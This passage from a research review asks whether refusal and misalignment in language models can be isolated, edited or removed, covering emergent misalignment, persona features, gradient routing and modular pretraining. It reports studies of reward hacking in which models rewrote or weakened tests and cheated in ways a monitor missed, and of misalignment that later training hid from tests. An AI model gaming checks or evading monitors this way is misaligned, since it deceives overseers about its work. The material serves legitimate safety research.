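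These before-and-after rates describe models right after the edit, so we don't know whether the improvement survives further training. If the link between violent words and refusal comes from safety training, more training of the same kind could restore it. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) changed the training instead. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, and varied only the replies to the harmful requests. These replies either opened with a stock phrase such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that" and then gave a reason, or gave only the reason. When trained without the phrase, Llama 3.1 8B answered more of the harmless but suspicious prompts, 71% instead of 39% on one test and 60% instead of 41% on another. It still answered 2% of the harmful requests in one set, but 6% instead of 2% in another.

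Changing the training data may generalize better than erasing a vector, though the two studies used different models and counted refusals differently. However, changing the data requires a developer to repeat the safety training, while erasing a vector works on a finished model.

### When a narrow change spreads

Fine-tuning can also change much more than the developer intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same kind of code as material for a security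 course, so the insecure code alone can't explain it.

Soligo and colleagues (2025) computed a direction for misalignment by subtracting a misaligned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. They found that adding this direction to the original model's activations produced up to 50% misaligned answers. Erasing it from other misaligned models, including ones fine-tuned on different data, made them behave better.

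In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects, and each dataset caused broad misalignment. Using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, they picked out 1,000 that had become more active after fine-tuning and steered the model with each one. Among the ten that affected misalignment most, the strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They propose that the original model had already learned such characters from its training text, and that strengthening one is an easy way to produce bad advice.

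Later work has extended these findings to other models and components. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), steering single features in four open models produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones back to nearly normal.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads in each version by how far they moved activations in the misaligned direction, and three heads were in the top five every time. Next they replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with those of the original model:

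| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed coherent, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the drop. However, the test used only nine prompts. Much of the medical model's misalignment also remained, which suggests that other mechanisms contribute to it.

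In Nadaf's experiments, the effect of removing a subspace depended on where and when it was removed. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read the same answers twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The differences between the activations defined a small subspace. Erasing it from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while erasing a random subspace of the same size left misalignment at 27.5%. Blocking the same subspace in the weight updates had no effect, with rates of 26.6% and 26.7%. Erasing it from the activations only after fine-tuning removed about a third of the misalignment.

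Three attempts to edit the misalignment out of the finished model's weights also failed. After one of them, Nadaf derived the subspace again and found about 97% of it inside the space the edit was supposed to have cleared. The directions that steer the activations apparently did not identify which weights to change, much as causal tracing did not for facts. Nadaf notes that all three edits used the same method to translate the subspace into weights, so a different method might work. The results also come from a single model.

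### What a shared direction means for separability

The shared direction could be evidence against separability, because training a model to misbehave in one area changes its behavior in many others. It could also be evidence of a separable cause, which a developer can find and weaken. Both readings are right, but about different pairs of mechanisms.

Suppose a model's bad medical advice is M = 3s + n and its harmful answers on other subjects are C = 3s, where s is a shared tendency toward harmful answers and n is a tendency toward bad medical advice alone. Both start at 0, and fine-tuning raises M to 1. Each gradient step moves s three times as far as n, because s has three times the effect on M. Training ends with s = 0.3 and n = 0.1, so C rises to 0.9, although no training example concerned other subjects. If the developer freezes s, training ends with n = 1 and C = 0, but each step makes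 only a tenth as much progress.

In this model, s is separable by manipulation, since an editor can set it to 0 without changing n. Bad medical advice isn't separable from other harmful answers under ordinary training, because the quickest way to learn it is to change s. This matches a later paper by Soligo and colleagues, which, according to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), concluded that models learn the broad solution because it is easier for the optimizer than the narrow one.

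It is less clear whether real models have anything like n. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well with less broad misalignment. When Nadaf erased the subspace during fine-tuning, the model also failed to learn the bad advice, and its score on the narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0. This would happen if giving reckless advice in one area depended entirely on the shared tendency. But Nadaf measured narrow-task learning and broad misalignment on the same alignment scale, so anything that made all answers safer would have lowered both.

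A single shared cause is too simple an explanation. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that different training data produced different patterns of misbehavior, none of which matched the effect of any single feature. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore measures eight kinds of misaligned behavior separately, and describes why the effects of narrow training spread so widely as an open question. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that explanations based on internal directions depend on subjective choices about how to define and manipulate those directions. This criticism is fair for labels such as "toxic persona" but weaker against the steering results, which hold regardless of what the feature is called.

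The most useful evidence for an editor comes from attempts to reverse the change. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned the insecure-code model on just 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Using the same amount of correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%. After further training, though, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The broad tendency toward misalignment and the narrow habit of writing insecure code can therefore change by different amounts, as s and n can.

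A low score after such a repair may also be misleading. *Knowingly Wrong* describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in which later harmless training hid the misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts that resembled the original training data. A developer who repairs a model after insecure-code training therefore has to test it on coding prompts too.

The same research applies to a developer who wants to reduce medical refusals by fine-tuning on answered medical questions. In the OpenAI experiments, training on correct health advice did not cause misalignment, but training on a dataset in which a quarter of the answers were subtly wrong caused some. When only 5% of the answers were wrong, the toxic persona feature was already more active, though the tests showed no misaligned behavior. The developer should have the answers checked before training and monitor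 features like this one during training, because a test of medical refusals alone would miss the change.

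## Networks trained to keep a behavior separate

If ordinary training leaves refusal entangled with other abilities, a developer can try to control where a network learns each behavior. Networks built this way may have the separability that ordinary models lack. Researchers can also use them to check whether tests for separability work, because the developers chose the networks' structure. Nobody knows the true refusal mechanism of an ordinary chat model, so nobody can say whether a test has described it correctly.

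### Gradient routing

During training, backpropagation works backward from the loss to find how much each weight should change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply these signals by numbers that depend on the training example. If v is a value inside the network and u runs over the values computed directly from it, the modified signal at v is

signal(v) = Σᵤ α(v, u) · signal(u) · ∂u/∂v

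Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training. Setting a connection's α to 0 stops an example from training the network through that connection, but the network still computes its answers in the usual way.

Cloud and colleagues use three steps to make a capability removable. They tested these steps on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, where the capability was writing about forests. The labeled data were the stories containing words such as "tree", which made up a fifth of the total.

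1. Expand: they add new neurons to certain layers.
2. Route: they train the model from scratch. On selected tokens in forest stories, they lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, so the new neurons do most of the learning. All other text updates everything as usual.
3. Ablate: they delete the new neurons, then train briefly on other stories to repair the damage.

They compared routing with data filtering, which trains a new model without the labeled stories. When every forest story had a label, filtering was the most robust to retraining on forest stories. When some labels were missing, routing removed more of the capability than filtering, but the model became worse at other stories in proportion to how much data they routed.

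In a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. The table shows how much the loss rose above its original value, measured on text about hazardous biology and on ordinary web text:

| | Hazardous biology | Ordinary web text |
|---|---|---|
| After deleting the neurons | +1.69 | +1.94 |
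| After brief repair on web text, then retraining on two biology examples | +0.18 | +0.03 |

Cloud and colleagues emphasize the second row, which shows a lasting loss of performance on virology and little other damage. The first row matters as much for separability. Deleting the neurons initially hurt performance on ordinary text more than on biology, so the rest of the network depended on them. The module was not separable by the standard of off-target effects until further training repaired the model.

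### Selective gradient masking and its cost

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), some of them at Anthropic, change the procedure to reduce this dependence. They reserve some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the unwanted topic, and sort the training data into three groups. Text labeled as the unwanted topic runs through the whole network but updates only the reserved weights. Text confidently labeled as something else runs with the reserved weights set to zero, so the network learns to work without them. Unlabeled text runs through the whole network and updates all the weights. After training, they permanently set the reserved weights to zero.

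They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted topic. It reserved one of 32 heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. The cost in general knowledge was equivalent to losing 5% to 6% of the training compute. They then fine-tuned on a mixture that was half biology and counted the steps until the model knew as much biology as one trained normally:

| Method of removal | Steps to recover | Biology tokens seen |
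|---|---|---|
| Unlearning applied to a finished model | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The unlearning method corrupts a finished model's internal representations of a topic, and its quick reversal suggests that most of the knowledge was still there. The small advantage of masking over the narrower filter means less, because the masked model was also slightly worse in general. Shilov and colleagues repeated the comparison with a filtered model whose training they had stopped early to make it equally weak, and the two models recovered at about the same rate in the later stages.

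Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to several removable modules in one model. Their method, GRAM, always updates a topic's module on text about that topic, but updates the shared core on only a fraction of those batches. They measure performance by compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would give the same loss. In a model trained on children's stories with four removable topics, the ratio was 0.94 for the core, 0.95 on average for retained topics, and 0.61 for one removed topic. The corresponding ratios for filtering were 0.96, 0.96 and 0.65.

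GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Roland and colleagues also switched on all four modules at once, which is close to the paired intervention described earlier. The virology score stayed the same, although they had never trained the model in that configuration. When they combined small adapters trained one topic at a time, performance on every topic dropped, which shows that modules that each work alone can interfere when combined.

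Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation survives instruction tuning or safety training, when models usually learn to refuse. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any Claude model.

### Routing a behavior

Refusal is a behavior, not a body of knowledge like virology or Lisp. Cloud and colleagues had routed behaviors only in a tiny grid world, where an agent learned to walk to diamonds with one part of its network and to ghosts with another. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used routing in language models to separate reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developer didn't intend.

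The method adds two sets of new neurons to a finished model. Answers that a monitor flags as hacks update only the "forget" set, while other answers update both. The developer deletes the forget set after training. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles by writing code and a test of that code. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, which the monitor caught, or by removing a rule from the test, which the monitor missed. Penalizing flagged answers led the model to cheat in the way the monitor missed on about 26% of puzzles. With flagged updates routed to the forget set instead, it cheated on up to 38% during training and almost never after the deletion. A control model with the same extra neurons but no routing still cheated on about 22% after the deletion.

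Ward and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B on examples of coding work. Half of the examples contained hacks, and only a fifth of those hacks were labeled. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the routed model never did, while the control without routing cheated on about 80% and a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%. The researchers acknowledge that ignoring an instruction may be undesirable. Without the prompt to cheat, the control also rarely cheated, and it solved more tasks than the routed model. Each method had only one training run.

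These experiments suggest that a behavior can be made separable under manipulation and training. But developers want to delete reward hacking, whereas they want to adjust refusal, and a refusal module that anyone with the weights could switch off would be a poor safeguard. To address false refusals, a developer might instead route only the refusals of harmless medical questions to a removable part. That would require labels for those refusals, and the rest of the network might still learn to refuse those questions.

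### Does the rest of the network learn it anyway?

The main objection to routing is that it only controls where a network learns from labeled examples, and the network can learn related knowledge from unlabeled ones. Cloud and colleagues answer with a hypothesis they call absorption. Under this hypothesis, a module that has learned something useful from labeled data also reduces errors on similar unlabeled data, so training does less to teach the rest of the network the same thing.

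A small calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose a behavior's strength is c + m, where c comes from the core and m from the module, and training raises the sum from 0 to 1. Labeled examples update only m, and unlabeled ones update both equally. If a share p of the examples has labels, c grows 1 − p times as fast as m, and training ends with

c = (1 − p) / (2 − p)

| Share labeled | Left in the core after removing the module | Left after filtering out labeled examples |
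|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 1 |

Filtering leaves the behavior fully intact because the unlabeled examples are enough to teach it. Ward and colleagues needed a control without routing because deleting any part of a network that was involved in training removes some of what the network learned, as the first row shows.

Real models show a similar advantage. With labels on half of the data, Roland and colleagues found that removed topics had a compute ratio of 0.60 under GRAM and 0.85 under filtering. Shilov and colleagues measured leakage by removing Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. The training data included 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. After the removal, the model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million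 to 64 million parameters. These are still tiny models, and Spanish is easier to tell from English than harmful medical questions are from harmless ones.

It is less certain whether absorption is the reason. Shilov and colleagues found that Spanish text mostly updated the reserved weights even when nothing forced it to. But the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so size alone doesn't show what those weights learned. Ward and colleagues didn't see a strong separation in their exploratory runs, and call their evidence for absorption weak. In the arithmetic experiment, the model may never have learned the unmonitored hacks simply because it had already found an easier one.

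In other work, networks learned things outside the parts meant to hold them. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) gave repeated documents their own neurons, to hold what the model memorized about them. Dropping those neurons raised the loss on the documents to only about 66% of its level in a model that hadn't memorized them, so some of the memorization was elsewhere. *Action Shaping* (2026) added a removable correction to the actions of reinforcement learning agents. Because the base network was training on the corrected actions, it learned to make the correction itself, even when the researchers blocked every gradient from the added part. A measure of how much of the correction remained in the added part ended at 0.06, compared with about 0.7 when they froze the base. Routing prevents this kind of learning in the base network for labeled examples but not for unlabeled ones.

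Even with perfect labels, data on other topics can teach a model much of what it needs for an excluded one. The filtered story model, for example, scored 0.65 on a topic it had never seen after training on stories about other topics. Biology textbooks likewise contain much of what someone would need to misuse biology. Cloud and colleagues, Roland and colleagues, and Anthropic all accept that some capabilities may be too entangled for any method to separate cleanly.

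Absorption can also make this worse, because the process that keeps unwanted knowledge out of the core can draw useful abilities into the module. If the module in the calculation recognizes harm, the model may also use that recognition to sort abusive posts. In that case, with half of the examples labeled, removing the module takes away two-thirds of what sorting depends on. Ward and colleagues list the absorption of useful abilities among the possible reasons that their method often did worse than penalties on the intended task.

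### Modules designed as independent mechanisms

Another line of work lets modules specialize on their own, without labels. It began with *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms*, by Parascandolo, Kilbertus and colleagues (2017). They altered images of handwritten digits in one of ten ways, such as shifting them left or inverting the contrast, and trained ten small networks, called experts, to undo the changes. Every expert tried every image, and a judge network scored the results. Only the highest-scoring expert learned from each image, which made it more likely to score highest on similar ones.

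In seven of ten runs, each expert learned to undo exactly one change. In the other three, one expert handled two changes and one handled none. The experts also worked on letters from unfamiliar alphabets, and applying three in a row undid three changes. The outcome depended heavily on starting every expert as a network that copied its input. From random starting points, only one run in ten went reasonably well.

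This is good evidence of specialization, but Parascandolo and colleagues neither minimized the dependence between experts nor reported a measure of it. They argue that the experts separate because the ten changes carry no information about each other, so getting better at one doesn't help with another. But refusing harmful requests and sorting abusive posts both depend on recognizing harm, so competition might well lead one expert to learn both. *Learning Causal Mechanisms through Orthogonal Neural Networks* (2023) argues that competition isn't enough even for images, and forces the experts' outputs to be perpendicular. As with refusal directions, being perpendicular doesn't make the mechanisms independent.

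In *Can Large Language Models Learn Independent Causal Mechanisms?*, Gendron, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) measured how independent the modules in their network were. Each module was a copy of Llama 2 7B with its own small set of trainable weights. A general module processed every input, and a router also sent each input to one of two specialists. A penalty discouraged the general module and the specialists from sharing information. The shared information and the correlation between the modules' activations fell sharply during training. But the activations remained correlated, more so on test questions than in training. Gendron and colleagues conclude that the modules still relied on a common mechanism from the original Llama.

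That conclusion is plausible because all the modules began as the same model. But correlation is weak evidence for it, since modules with independent mechanisms can still have correlated activations when they are given the same text.

Gendron and colleagues also trained the modular system on one kind of puzzle and then on another. Its accuracy on the symbolic version of the first puzzles fell from 95.0% to 90.1%, while an ordinary Llama trained in the same order ended at 37.6%. On the version written in words, though, the modular system's accuracy fell from 65.3% to 8.9%. They explain that training on the later puzzles didn't update the specialist modules for the earlier ones, but did change how the system combined the modules' outputs. Protecting a refusal module from later training would therefore not protect refusals if the layers that use its output could still change.

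### Planted circuits

To check a test's accuracy, researchers need a network whose mechanism they already know. Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformers, provides such networks, but most of their weights are zero, unlike those of trained models. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits while keeping the weights more realistic. Most of the circuits came from Tracr programs, and one was a simplified version of the name-task circuit.

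They began with an existing method that uses interchange interventions as a training signal, penalizing the network whenever its output after a swap differs from the intended algorithm's. This turned out to be insufficient. Suppose the network should compute 3x + 2, and only part p belongs to the circuit:

p = 3x, q = x, r = −x

output = p + q + r + 2

The output is always right, and swapping p always has the intended effect, so interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. But q and r both affect the output, and their effects cancel. Gupta and colleagues found that networks trained this way did have parts outside the circuit that influenced the answer. They therefore penalized any change in the output when they swapped a part outside the circuit. In this example, swapping q alone would reveal the problem.

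They then ran five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the models and scored how well each method ranked the true connections above the others. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal matters, did best. Edge attribution patching, a faster method that estimates the same effects from gradients, did poorly, but an improved version that averages gradients over several steps was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. A method that learns which components to mask did clearly worse than ACDC. A randomly chosen ACDC score beat a randomly chosen score from that method about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, using circuits people had worked out by hand, had found little difference between these two methods. The ranking may be somewhat unfair to gradient methods, because training to perfect accuracy had left these models with unusually small gradients.

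Whether ablation identifies the planted circuit also depends on the kind of ablation. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with averages or with values from other inputs, only parts inside the circuit mattered. When they used zeros, parts outside it mattered too. One explanation is that a part outside the circuit may always output the same number, say 4. Its average and its value on any other input are then also 4, so only replacing it with 0 changes what later parts receive. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may not be entirely accurate, but they also point to known problems with zero ablation.

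### Which tests have faced a known answer

| Test | Network with a known answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange intervention accuracy | Small transformers trained to follow a circuit | Can be perfect while other parts affect the output |
| Automatic circuit finding | 16 InterpBench models | Success varies widely between methods |
| Equivalence, independence and minimality | Two compiled transformers | The true circuits passed |
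| Transfer between circuits | Six small networks with two separate rules | Detected the separation |
| Overlap between weight updates | None known | |
| Invariance across languages and formats | None known | |
| Representational independence of directions | None known | |
| Double dissociation of harm and refusal | None known | |
| Graded doses for self-repair | None known | |

Most tests that have been checked against a known answer assess whether a proposed circuit is correct. The tests that bear most directly on whether two safety mechanisms are separate have not been checked this way. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) comes closer with a measure of how much two computations share a mechanism. It checks the measure on a Tracr model with known ablations, but does not establish that the measure works on circuits a network has learned.

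InterpBench can't fill this gap because each of its models has only one circuit. A suitable benchmark would plant two behaviors in each network and vary how much they share, as e does in the first toy model. Researchers could then check whether each test measures more entanglement as e rises, and how often it wrongly identifies two independent mechanisms when there is only one. Networks trained with GRAM already contain several modules and are much larger, so they could also serve as a check. This check would be rougher because some of what a module is supposed to hold may also be in the core, so the correct answer is known only approximately.
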